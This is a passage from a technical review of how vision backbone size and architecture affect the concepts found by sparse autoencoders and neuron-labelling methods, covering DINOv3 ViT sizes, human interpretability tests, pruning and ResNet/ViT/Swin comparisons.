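Larger backbones usually have activation vectors with more dimensions, so feature directions can overlap less. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√*d* in magnitude, which is 0.051 for ViT-S (384 dimensions) and 0.031 for ViT-L (1,024 dimensions).

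If *n* other features are present at strength 1, they typically change the projection onto one feature's direction by √(*n*/*d*). With 20 other features, the change is 0.23 in ViT-S, 0.16 in ViT-B and 0.14 in ViT-L. An absent feature can therefore appear to be present at about these strengths.

This calculation assumes that all three backbones represent the same features. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a small network may noisily simulate a larger, sparser one with one neuron per feature. But a larger backbone may use its extra dimensions to represent more features. If ViT-L represents 53 features in a patch and ViT-S represents 20, the interference is equally strong in both.

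A backbone too small to represent every feature separately can leave some out or represent them along overlapping directions. If it leaves some out, a dictionary should find fewer concepts, but they should be as clear as those from a larger backbone. If the features overlap, the concepts may be less clear, though a dictionary can partly separate them. A single neuron can't, so under the superposition argument, a larger backbone should improve the clarity of individual neurons more than that of dictionary atoms.

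### Three sizes of DINOv3

Beattie and colleagues trained dictionaries on DINOv3's ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L and scored them on ADE20K's object labels. Every dictionary was a Matryoshka SAE with 16,384 atoms and no TopK. As in their other ADE20K tests, the researchers used the labelled training images to choose which dictionary to report for each layer. These are the results for the last layer:

| Backbone | mAP | Coverage | Purity@16 | Probe *R* | Unexplained variance | L0 |
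|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 0.203 | 0.245 | 0.742 | 0.434 | 0.294 | 95.1 |
| ViT-B | 0.312 | 0.430 | 0.812 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 89.9 |
| ViT-L | 0.319 | 0.450 | 0.809 | 0.403 | 0.703 | 6.5 |

The coverage figures correspond to 37, 65 and 68 of the 151 classes. The 64 million extra weights in ViT-B added 28 classes, while a further 217 million in ViT-L added only three. (Another table in the paper gives ViT-L's coverage as 0.405 for what seems to be the same dictionary. No whole number of classes out of 151 gives 0.405, so two digits were probably swapped.)

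Beattie and colleagues conclude that larger models give better matches to labelled concepts. The evidence is much stronger for the step from ViT-S to ViT-B than for the step from ViT-B to ViT-L. Each row describes only one selected dictionary, so a new training run could easily reverse a difference of 0.007 in mAP.

Probe *R* was almost the same for ViT-S and ViT-B, and lowest for ViT-L. It can disagree with average precision because the two measures treat narrow and broad atoms differently. Suppose a class makes up 1 per cent of all patches. A narrow atom is active on half of these patches and nowhere else. A broad atom is active on all of them, but also on 2 per cent of the other patches. If each atom is simply on or off, the scores are:

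| Atom | Average precision | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Broad | 0.34 | 0.66 |

A narrow atom that makes no false detections scores higher on average precision than a broad atom that misses nothing, but lower on *R*. ViT-L's dictionary used only 6.5 atoms per patch, so its atoms may have been narrow. That would explain why it had the highest mAP but the lowest *R*.

### Layer depth

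Beattie and colleagues also compared six layers in the second half of each backbone. ViT-L has 24 layers and the other two have 12, so each row below compares layers at the same relative depth:

| Layer in ViT-S and ViT-B | Layer in ViT-L | mAP, ViT-S | mAP, ViT-B | mAP, ViT-L | Coverage, ViT-S | Coverage, ViT-B | Coverage, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14 | 0.044 | 0.055 | 0.076 | 0.053 | 0.066 | 0.079 |
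| 8 | 16 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.117 | 0.086 | 0.073 | 0.152 |
| 9 | 18 | 0.071 | 0.109 | 0.090 | 0.086 | 0.126 | 0.099 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.099 | 0.191 | 0.152 | 0.093 | 0.272 | 0.179 |
| 11 | 22 | 0.160 | 0.246 | 0.267 | 0.205 | 0.371 | 0.384 |
| 12 | 24 | 0.203 | 0.312 | 0.319 | 0.245 | 0.430 | 0.450 |

Within this range, layer choice mattered more than backbone size. In every model, mAP more than quadrupled between the first and last rows, whereas ViT-L's final score was only 1.6 times that of ViT-S. ViT-L scored higher than ViT-B at four of the six depths and lower at the other two.

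Cutting off a large backbone's last blocks is a poor way to reduce the number of parameters. The first 20 blocks of ViT-L have about 252 million parameters, and their output gave an mAP of 0.152. The first 10 blocks of ViT-B have about 71 million and gave 0.191. The full ViT-S has 22 million and gave 0.203.

In ViT-S, purity fell from 0.744 at layer 7 to 0.511 at layer 9, then rose to 0.742 at layer 12. The atoms at layer 7 were about as pure as those at layer 12, but they covered only eight classes, compared with 37 at layer 12.

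The last layer isn't best for every task either. In the butterfly experiment, atoms from layer 22 of ViT-L separated the subspecies better than atoms from layer 24. Wing markings are much finer than most objects in ADE20K, so the last few layers are worth checking when the concepts are small.

### What else differed between the three sizes

The dictionaries for ViT-S and ViT-B had similar numbers of active atoms per patch (L0), about 95 and 90, so L0 probably doesn't explain the gap between them. ViT-L's dictionary had only 6.5, which makes its results hard to compare with the others. Beattie and colleagues tried sparsity penalties that were each at least three times the previous one, so they may have missed better values of L0 for any of the three backbones.

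The type of dictionary can matter as much as the backbone. In the earlier comparison of SAEs on ViT-L, mAP varied more with the type of SAE than it does here between ViT-S and ViT-L. Using TopK increased the number of classes ViT-L covered from 68 to 87. It might have helped ViT-B as much, so a fair comparison would use TopK with the same *k* on all three backbones.

Keeping the width at 16,384 also gave the backbones different expansion factors: 43 for ViT-S, 21 for ViT-B and 16 for ViT-L. It isn't clear which model this favoured, because extra atoms can capture rarer concepts but can also split common ones.

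Training on longer activation vectors also takes more computation, which might have given the larger models better dictionaries. Beattie and colleagues argue against this explanation because the larger models' activations were harder to reconstruct, even though their atoms matched the labels better. The argument isn't conclusive, because reconstruction error predicts concept scores poorly. Extra computation could have improved the concepts without improving the reconstruction.

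Meta distilled all three backbones from the same teacher, a larger model whose outputs they were trained to imitate. Beattie and colleagues conjecture that all three therefore learned the same set of concepts. If so, ViT-S has lower coverage because its concepts are harder to extract, not because they are missing. Training a supervised probe on ViT-S for each class that only the ViT-B dictionary covered could test this. If the probes found those classes, the ViT-S dictionary would have missed concepts that the backbone had learned. A small backbone trained without a teacher might learn fewer concepts.

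### Testing single neurons on people

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether larger models have neurons that people find easier to understand. One reason to expect this was that larger models might need less superposition. They chose nine models with between 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) and 89 million (ConvNeXt-B), and picked 84 neurons or channels from each at random. The test works as follows:

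1. Show a participant nine images that activate the neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly.
2. Show two new images, one from each end of the neuron's range.
3. Ask which of the two activates the neuron more.

With photographs as the examples, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Few differences between models were statistically significant. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, the newest designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million didn't raise scores either.

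People could score 80 per cent without understanding most of what a neuron does, because the two new images were the most and least activating in all of ImageNet. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images for two of the models, accuracy fell sharply. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of size, because most of the models differed in architecture too.

By contrast, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that wider and more accurate models tended to have more specialised neurons, each with a single meaning. It measures a neuron's clarity automatically, as the average similarity between the neuron's example images, computed with a separate image model. As with the Monosemanticity Score, a neuron can score highly by responding to a very narrow set of images.

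Some of that trend may come from better training rather than size. The same paper compares two ResNet-50 models with the same number of weights, one trained more extensively. The less trained model used one mop-like concept to recognise both mops and Komondors, a dog breed with a corded coat, while the other had learned a concept specific to the breed.

### Pointing at atoms and describing them

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the two-image test is flawed because people can often choose correctly by elimination. For example, if the weakly activating images include corn, a participant can reject a new picture of corn without knowing what the neuron responds to.

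One experiment measured this effect by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the neuron's activation range, which reveal very little. Accuracy should then have fallen to 50 per cent, but it was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for ViT-B/32, a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches.

In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order. But a higher baseline leaves less room to improve, and both models gained about 57 per cent of the possible improvement over their baselines, so neither is clearly ahead. Nobody measured baselines for the other seven models, so size could have a small benefit that the 2023 results don't show.

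Colin and colleagues then designed a test without a pair of images to choose between, and applied it to SAE atoms:

1. Train a TopK SAE with 38 active atoms on each backbone's patch tokens, using an expansion factor of 10.
2. Train a linear classifier on the backbone, and find the three atoms that most influence its prediction for each of 559 varied images. Leave out atoms that are active on more than 10 per cent of patches.
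3. Show participants a synthetic image that activates the atom, nine photographs that do so strongly, and heatmaps of where the atom responds.
4. Ask them to click where the atom should respond in a new photograph, or to describe the atom in a short sentence.

The clicks give a score for localizability, meaning how well people can predict where an atom responds. Let *p* be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a lower value than the clicked pixel, and *m* the share with a value below the heatmap's average. Then

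score = 0.5 × *p*/*m*, if *p* is less than *m*  
score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*)/(1 − *m*), otherwise

If 70 per cent of pixels are below average, a click at the 85th percentile scores 0.75 and a click at the 35th scores 0.25. Colin and colleagues treat 0.5 as chance because it corresponds to a pixel of average value. However, random clicks would average only 0.40 for this atom, and less if *m* were higher, as it tends to be when an atom responds in a small area. The scale therefore slightly underrates such atoms.

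The descriptions give two more scores. Plausibility is the similarity, according to CLIP, between a description and the parts of the nine photographs where the atom responds most. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same atom. These are the results from 377 participants, with localizability multiplied by 100:

| Backbone | Training | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
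|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | class labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | class labels | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | images only | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 ViT-B | images only | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP ViT-B | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP ViT-B | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

Among the models trained with class labels, people could locate ViT-B's atoms better than ViT-S's, but the descriptions of both models' atoms fitted equally well. The difference in localizability is unlikely to come from how much variance the SAEs explained, since the share was almost the same for both, about 71.5 per cent. Using a different method to make the heatmaps lowered the scores, but ViT-B still led with 73.8 to ViT-S's 69.2. ViT-B also led, with 86.4 to 80.2, when the comparison included only atoms that recurred when training was repeated.

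The backbones also differed in dictionary size, because a fixed expansion factor gave ViT-S 3,840 atoms and ViT-B 7,680. The larger dictionary may have contributed to the gap between them. The comparison covers only one pair of backbones.

How a backbone was trained mattered more than its size. The four foundation models, general-purpose backbones trained without ImageNet's class labels, all scored lower than the label-trained ViT-B on these three measures. They also scored lower than the label-trained ViT-S, despite having about four times as many weights, although the best of them scored only slightly lower on localizability.

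Colin and colleagues found that models whose atoms responded in more compact regions had higher localizability, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Accuracy on ImageNet and ADE20K did not correlate significantly with any of the interpretability scores. But with only six models, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.8 to be significant, so this result can't rule out a moderate relationship.

People's confidence was also a poor guide, since participants were most confident about DINOv2's atoms, which had the lowest localizability and agreement. A user comparing two backbones should therefore test whether people can predict where atoms respond, not just ask which atoms seem clearer.

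### Why label scores and human scores can disagree

mAP and coverage depend on the best atom for each labelled class. A dictionary with 65 excellent atoms and thousands of obscure ones can score well. Colin and colleagues instead tested the atoms that most influenced a classifier, whether or not they matched a label. A larger backbone could therefore cover more classes without making its typical atom any easier to understand.

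Scoring atoms against ADE20K's labels also misses unlabelled concepts that people recognise easily, such as a shiny red surface. But an atom that matches "wall" perfectly may be hard to identify from nine photographs, because the walls might share several other properties.

The two studies also held different things fixed. Beattie and colleagues used the same number of atoms for every backbone, while Colin and colleagues kept the expansion factor and the number of active atoms the same. The backbones in the size comparisons were also trained differently, by distillation from a DINOv3 teacher in one study and with class labels in the other.

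Even so, the studies partly agree about ViT-S and ViT-B. ViT-B was better than ViT-S on mAP, coverage and localizability, and about equal on probe *R* and plausibility. Colin and colleagues didn't test a ViT-L, so the evidence for using a model larger than ViT-B is limited to small gains in label scores.

These results don't show whether small backbones leave features out or overlap them. ViT-S's low coverage and good plausibility would fit a backbone with fewer concepts that are just as clear. Its lower purity and localizability suggest the concepts are also somewhat blurred.

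### Convolutional networks under 1.5 million weights

Even ViT-S is too large for some cameras and microcontrollers. In *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025) studied much smaller convolutional networks, including MobileNets, which were designed for phones. They asked whether networks with fewer than 1.5 million weights depend on interference between features.

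They added a function called SoLU to each block, just before the block adds its result to the running sum. It multiplies each number by its softmax weight, which is large only when the number is larger than the others:

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*)

For example, it turns (3, 1, 0) into about (2.5, 0.1, 0), so the strongest channel keeps most of its value. It turns (2, 2, 0) into about (0.9, 0.9, 0), so two equally active channels both lose more than half. Layer normalisation then rescales the result. If a network relies on many channels being active together, this change should reduce its accuracy.

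Hollard and colleagues placed several types of block in the same overall network and trained each version on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. SoLU reduced accuracy by nearly 50 per cent with blocks from MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3, but by only about 1 per cent with ConvNeXt-style blocks. With blocks from MobileNeXt, another small network, it reduced accuracy by 42 per cent when they used batch normalisation, which relies on statistics from a whole batch of images, and by 4 per cent when they used layer normalisation.

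One study concludes that relying on interference works badly in very small networks, which fits its finding that older designs can beat newer ones at this scale. On ImageNet, a MobileNetV1 with 1.3 million weights reached 63.7 per cent accuracy, while a MobileNetV3 with 1.6 million reached 58 per cent. A new block designed in the study to reduce interference also scaled better than MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3.

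The link to superposition is indirect, because SoLU can make a network harder to train for other reasons. In MobileNetV3, the channels' activation maps were already mostly close to orthogonal, and adding SoLU made them more alike. Hollard and colleagues attribute this to SoLU overreacting when two features occur together, but the result shows that SoLU doesn't simply remove overlap.

The study measured interference and accuracy but didn't look for concepts. Its results suggest that a tiny backbone need not depend heavily on interference, which is encouraging for concept discovery. Someone would still have to train a dictionary on one of these networks to see whether its concepts are clear.

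### ViT-Tiny, distilled models and pruned models

ViT-Tiny has only about 5.5 million weights. The closest thing to a concept result for it comes from Järve and colleagues, who traced class-token atoms through training. They counted an atom as class-specific if its activity for one ImageNet class was more than twice that for any other. In the set of atoms they sorted by type, 70 of 825 active atoms met this test after the first epoch, and 461 of 1,406 did after the last. Another 42 of those 1,406 responded to a small group of related classes, such as similar animals.

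Järve and colleagues' work shows that ViT-Tiny, a backbone of about 5.5 million weights, can produce atoms related to recognisable categories. But they didn't measure how many labelled concepts the atoms recovered or compare ViT-Tiny with a larger model. They also point out that a dictionary of 960 atoms can't have a separate atom for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the size of the dictionary may have limited the result as much as the size of the backbone did. No published study appears to have scored ViT-Tiny's patch-token concepts against labels or tested them on people.

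The DINOv3 results show that useful concepts can be found in distilled models, but they don't show what distillation itself contributes. Testing that would require training the same small architecture with and without a teacher and comparing the dictionaries, and no such comparison appears to exist. *Transferring Visual Explanations* (2026) compares teachers with their students, but it measures whether heatmaps of the image regions behind a prediction overlap with the labelled object. A student's heatmaps could overlap with the object even if its concepts can't be separated.

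Pruning removes weights from a trained network, often those closest to zero. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (Frankle and Bau, 2019) came closest to testing its effect on concepts, by counting the neurons in ResNet-50 that matched labelled concepts. The number stayed the same until more than 90 per cent of the weights were gone. This is encouraging, but it covers only single neurons and concepts that people had already named.

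The later paper *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability* (2024) used a different measure, an automatic interpretability score for neurons, and found no significant relationship between this score and the amount of pruning in GoogLeNet. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel introduced this kind of score in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024) to replace tests on people. Some pruned networks with extremely low accuracy still scored well, so a good score is weak evidence that a network has kept the concepts it needs for its task.

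Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Pruning Benefit Vision Representations?*, pruned two ResNets, a ViT-B/32 and a Swin model in steps of 20 per cent. They measured how well heatmaps and unsupervised object detection matched annotated objects. Removing 15 per cent of the weights from ResNet-18, or about 26 per cent from ResNet-50, improved both accuracy and the heatmaps. No level of pruning improved both in ViT-B/32, and its object detection deteriorated sharply after 95 per cent of its weights were removed.

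None of these studies trained a concept dictionary before and after pruning. The method Cassano and colleagues used removes individual weights, which doesn't shorten the activation vectors. A pruned ViT-B would still produce 768 numbers per patch, so its dictionary would need as many weights as the original's. Distilling it into ViT-S would halve the size of a dictionary with the same number of atoms.

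### Choosing a size under a limit

The choice of backbone size depends first on the purpose of the analysis. Explaining a small model already in use requires analysing that model, because a larger backbone may have learned different concepts. Someone who only wants to find patterns in a collection of photographs can use any backbone, and can run a large one once and save its activations.

For finding objects with DINOv3, ViT-B is a reasonable default if it fits within the parameter limit. With 16,384 atoms, the backbone and dictionary together have about 111 million weights, a third as many as with ViT-L. They covered nearly as many of ADE20K's classes. ViT-L did better with TopK, so it is worth testing when the limit allows, but it may not improve results enough to justify its extra weights.

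A small experiment can show whether ViT-B is worth its extra weights for a particular set of images:

1. Train TopK SAEs with the same number of active atoms on both backbones, so that L0 doesn't differ.
2. Use 6,144 atoms for ViT-S, and both 6,144 and 12,288 for ViT-B. This allows comparisons at the same width and at the same expansion factor.
3. Train each dictionary with two seeds, for six runs in total.
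4. Mix random atoms from all the dictionaries and ask people to predict where they respond in new photographs, without revealing which backbone they came from.
5. Separately, check how many of the concepts that matter to the user each dictionary contains.

If ViT-B does better than ViT-S with 6,144 atoms, the improvement comes from the backbone. If it does better only with 12,288, the improvement comes from the extra atoms, and a wider dictionary on ViT-S may achieve it with fewer parameters.

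When the concepts are small parts, ViT-S on larger images is also worth trying. At 448 × 448 pixels, it needs about 45 billion operations per image, compared with 35 billion for ViT-B at 224 × 224, but it has 64 million fewer weights. It also divides the image into four times as many patches, so an eye that shares one patch with the rest of the face in the smaller image could fill its own patch.

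## Comparing transformers with convolutional and hierarchical networks

If a dictionary for a ViT contains clearer concepts than one for a ResNet-50, the reason may be the architecture, or it may be a difference in the number of weights, the training, the layer and grid that supplied the activations, or the size of the dictionary. No published comparison appears to hold all of these other factors fixed.

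### What a fair comparison would match

Some freely available backbones are fairly well matched in size and training. ViT-S, Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T and ResNet-50 have 22 to 29 million weights, and all have versions trained with labels on ImageNet-1k. Among models trained without labels, DINOv3's smallest ConvNeXt and its slightly enlarged ViT-S have 29 million weights each, and Meta distilled both from the same teacher. The teacher is a transformer, however, so the ConvNeXt may have learned concepts that it wouldn't have learned without distillation.

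The grid is harder to match, because a ViT ends with 14 × 14 positions and the other three networks end with 7 × 7. One solution is to compare them at the end of the third of the four stages:

| Backbone | Where to take activations | Grid | Numbers per position | Share of blocks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | after block 10 of 12 | 14 × 14 | 384 | 83% |
| Swin-T | after block 10 of 12 | 14 × 14 | 384 | 83% |
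| ConvNeXt-T | after block 15 of 18 | 14 × 14 | 384 | 83% |
| ResNet-50 | after block 13 of 16 | 14 × 14 | 1,024 | 81% |

Here the first three backbones have the same grid, relative depth and activation length. A dictionary of 6,144 atoms needs 4.7 million weights for each of them and 12.6 million for ResNet-50.

The drawback is that the last layers often contain the most object concepts. In DINOv3's ViT-S, the dictionary for layer 10 covered 14 of ADE20K's classes, compared with 37 for layer 12. The last layers are therefore worth comparing too. ConvNeXt-T produces a 14 × 14 grid in its last layers if the images are 448 pixels wide, but it then needs about 18 billion multiply-adds per image, about three times as many as the enlarged ViT-S needs for a 224-pixel image. Matching the grids this way therefore doesn't match the amount of computation.

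At the last layer, ConvNeXt-T's activation vectors have twice as many dimensions as ViT-S's, so a careful study would compare the two networks once with dictionaries that have the same number of atoms and once with dictionaries that have the same number of weights.

### How concepts build up from layer to layer

Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, traced concepts through three convolutional networks (ResNet-50, VGG16 and MobileNetV3), ViT-B and MViT, a hierarchical transformer. Their method, which predates most work on SAEs in vision, treats one class at a time:

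1. Run 50 images of the class through the network and cluster the deepest chosen layer's activations to divide each image into regions. Subdivide each region using the activations of the next earlier layer, and continue back to the earliest layer.
2. Set everything outside a region to zero, resize the result to the input size and run it through the network. At each layer, cluster these activations with k-means. The cluster centres are the concepts.
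3. To link an earlier concept to a later one, move the earlier activations slightly towards the earlier concept. The strength of the link is the share of the later concept's regions for which this brings the later activation closer to the later concept's centre.

Across 50 ImageNet classes and four layers, all the networks had, on average, many weakly linked concepts in early layers and fewer, more strongly linked ones in later layers. The number of links per concept fell with depth in the convolutional networks but stayed about the same in the transformers until the final layer. The links into the final layer also varied more in strength in the transformers, which Kowal and colleagues suggest may help these networks distinguish important concepts from unimportant ones. This explanation is speculative because link strength, like a TCAV score, measures how often an effect has the right direction,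 not how large it is.

The average size of the regions also differed. These are their shares of the image, in per cent:

| Network | First layer | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 4.2 | 11.9 | 23.9 | 47.9 |
| VGG16 | 3.5 | 6.8 | 15.5 | 46.8 |
| MViT | 7.5 | 15.2 | 28.1 | 50.1 |
| ViT-B | 10.0 | 24.4 | 35.8 | 54.1 |

In the early layers, regions were about twice as large in the transformers, which makes sense because attention can combine information from distant parts of an image from the first layer. By the last layer, the difference had almost disappeared.

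All the networks ended with about two concepts per class, usually the object and its background. This may be partly due to the method, which chooses the number of regions using a score defined only for two or more clusters. Each region covered about half the image, which implies that the method usually chose two.

A second analysis covered every layer of VGG16, MobileNetV3 and MViT for ten classes. In all three, the number of concepts peaked at around 20, between 30 and 40 per cent of the way through the network. MobileNetV3 has a few million weights and VGG16 has 138 million, so a small backbone doesn't necessarily yield fewer concepts per class. The study didn't test whether people found the small network's concepts equally clear.

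The comparison used the same images and layers at roughly the same relative depth, but the backbones differed in size. The number of low-level concepts also depended on training. Versions of ResNet-50 and VGG16 trained without labels, or on images with altered textures, had fewer than the standard versions.

The method needs little data but a lot of computing time to analyze every layer. A four-layer analysis averaged 15 minutes per class on one graphics processor, and an analysis of all layers took 36 hours.

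### Covering a classifier with five concepts

MCD, the method that represents concepts as subspaces, gives a more direct comparison of a ResNet with a hierarchical transformer. Vielhaben and colleagues found five concepts for the ImageNet class "beach wagon" (an estate car) in the last layer of three networks. They then computed MCD's completeness score, which measures how much of the class weights the concepts cover:

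| Network | Completeness with five concepts | Accuracy on ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Swin | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 0.49 | 0.84 |

The two ResNets have the same architecture but differ far more than the original ResNet-50 and Swin do. The newer training procedure included a loss that treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Across ten classes, 30 concepts from the retrained network had lower completeness than three from the original. This means that the retrained network's class weights point in directions that a few concepts don't cover, not that its concepts are worse. Vielhaben and colleagues take this as a sign of a richer feature space.

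The networks also differ in size and activation length. The paper calls the transformer "Swin-T", but its weights belong to a larger variant with about 71 million parameters, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50. Swin's activations have 768 numbers and ResNet-50's have 2,048, which makes high completeness easier to reach in Swin. Five random concepts that together span 220 dimensions would have an expected completeness of 220/768 = 0.29 in Swin but only 0.11 in ResNet-50. The original ResNet-50's score is therefore more impressive than the small gap between 0.89 and 0.84 suggests.

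The paper contradicts itself about which concepts are broad. It first describes the original ResNet-50's concepts (car body, windows, roof, wheels and street) as narrower than those of Swin and the retrained ResNet-50, which relate to broader views of the car. It later summarizes Swin and the original ResNet-50 as using broader concepts and the retrained ResNet-50 as using narrower ones. The first passage may refer to how much of the car a concept covers, and the second to how few concepts are needed to cover the class weights. Only Swin's concepts are described as broad in both passages, and that impression comes from looking at example images. The Swin maps also had a coarser display resolution, which could make its concepts look broader than they are.

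### Sparse autoencoders and neuron labels

Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the final output of DINOv2, CLIP and a ResNet, using one vector per image. They varied the sparsity setting, the expansion factor (8, 16 or 32) and the type of SAE (ReLU, TopK or gated). A gated SAE computes whether an atom is active separately from how strongly it is active.

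To test the codes, they trained a linear classifier on ImageNet and applied it to other collections with the same kinds of label. These are the accuracies in per cent, first with the original vectors and then with the codes from an SAE with an expansion factor of 8:

| Test images | DINOv2 | CLIP | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 83.2 → 83.8 | 79.7 → 81.9 | 80.1 → 78.3 |
| New photographs | 75.0 → 75.5 | 70.2 → 72.5 | 68.6 → 66.4 |
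| Sketches | 62.2 → 63.4 | 53.5 → 53.8 | 28.8 → 25.4 |
| Difficult photographs | 58.2 → 61.8 | 42.1 → 39.6 | 5.0 → 2.6 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other art | 75.2 → 66.3 | 57.5 → 55.8 | 27.3 → 23.2 |

The codes improved four of the five results for DINOv2 and three for CLIP, but none for the ResNet. A poor choice of dictionary probably doesn't explain the ResNet result, because Olson and colleagues report in a supplement that trends for the ResNet were very consistent across SAE types and expansion factors.

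The result still doesn't show that convolutional networks suit SAEs less well. The ResNet was trained only on ImageNet, while the other two models were trained on much larger and more varied collections, and Olson and colleagues attribute the ResNet's results to this difference. Size is another confound, since the DINOv2 model has 40 layers and 1,536 numbers per vector, which matches the version with about 1.1 billion weights. A classifier can also perform well on codes whose atoms nobody can interpret.

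Olson and colleagues ran a test closer to human concepts, but only on DINOv2. They looked for atoms that respond to a whole category in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings that includes ImageNet's classes. In layer 36, 90 atoms responded to every ImageNet class in a broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and to no other classes. Running the same test on a ConvNeXt would allow a direct comparison.

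In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) studied ResNet-50 and a better-matched pair, ViT-B with 86 million weights and ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. They tested whether a neuron gets the same name when the images used to name it change. From a set of images, they drew 100 new sets of the same size, with repeats allowed, and named every neuron again with each set. They used CLIP-Dissect, which compares a neuron's activity with CLIP's scores for a list of words, and NetDissect, which compares its activation map with labelled regions.

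| Measure | Naming method | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often the most common name won | CLIP-Dissect | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| How often the most common name won | NetDissect | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
| Names needed to cover 90% of runs | CLIP-Dissect | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |
| Names needed to cover 90% of runs | NetDissect | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |

ViT-B had the least stable names with CLIP-Dissect and the most stable with NetDissect, so the table gives no overall ranking of the architectures. The CLIP-Dissect results fit the expectation that features line up with single neurons more often in a ResNet than in a transformer's residual stream, but the NetDissect results don't. The size of the final grid can't explain why NetDissect gave such different results for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-B, because both networks shrink their grids by the same factor.

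A stable name can still be wrong. If a neuron responds to mountain ridges but the list of names contains only "mountain" and "sky", it may get one of these names every time. The procedure is still a useful check on any name, and it applies to SAE atoms as well as neurons. It adds little computation because the activations need computing only once. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-B, 100 repetitions added about 30 per cent to the running time.

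### Concepts learned from labelled examples

*Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison, covering 12 backbones, but it uses concepts chosen by experts rather than discovering them. It trains a linear classifier for each concept on labelled examples, then combines the predictions with expert rules to explain an image's class. The accuracy of the concept classifiers shows how well a linear classifier can recognise known concepts from each backbone's features, not whether an unsupervised method would find them.

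The main test used artificial images, each containing some of 16 abstract patterns at random positions and sizes. Each classifier learned from 500 images with its pattern and 500 without. Guessing would be 50 per cent accurate.

| Backbone | Weights | Training | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 88 million | labels, ImageNet-22k | 95.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 198 million | hidden parts of images, then labels | 93.3% |
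| ViT-B | 86 million | DINO, images only | 92.8% |
| SwinV2-S | 50 million | labels, ImageNet-1k | 91.9% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | SigLIP 2, images and text | 91.6% |
| Swin-B | 88 million | labels, ImageNet-1k | 90.0% |
| BEiT-L (plain transformer) | 304 million | hidden parts of images, then labels | 89.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | labels, newer procedure | 87.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 million | labels, original procedure | 79.9% |
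| ViT-B | 86 million | MAE, hidden parts of images | 79.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | labels, newer procedure | 73.6% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 198 million | hidden parts of images only | 56.9% |

The two ConvNeXt V2-L models came second and last, although they have the same architecture and number of weights. Both learned to fill in hidden parts of images, but only the stronger one then trained further with labels. The three ViT-B models differed by up to 13 percentage points, whereas the best ViT-B and the best Swin-B were only 2.4 points apart. Training on ImageNet-22k, which is much larger than ImageNet-1k, was associated with a gain of 5.2 points for Swin-B.

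The weaker ConvNeXt may have represented the patterns despite its low score. A separate classifier trained on its output identified the image's class, which depends on the patterns, with 94.7 per cent accuracy. That classifier had 15,000 training images, while each concept classifier had 1,000, and it may have used clues in the background. Some of the information may also have been in a form that was hard for a linear classifier to learn from few examples.

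The ResNets all scored below the Swin models and the fully trained ConvNeXt, but a side effect of batch normalisation may have affected their accuracy. Batch normalisation stores running averages of the activations, and these can change even when the network's weights are frozen. Mirhaji and colleagues checked two of the ResNets and found that the weights were intact but the stored averages had all changed. Swin, ConvNeXt and ViT normally use layer normalisation, which stores no such averages. Switching a ResNet to evaluation mode before collecting activations keeps its averages fixed.

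A smaller test on photographs of bees used four concepts, such as a fuzzy body or pollen on the hind legs. Swin-B trained on ImageNet-22k reached 97.7 per cent, the further-trained ConvNeXt V2-L 96.4, ViT-B with DINO 96.2 and the original ResNet-50 85.5. Here too, the three leading designs had similar scores. These scores are probably slightly too high, because 21 of the 577 test entries were copies of images used in training. Both tests used a single random seed.

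### Separating training from architecture

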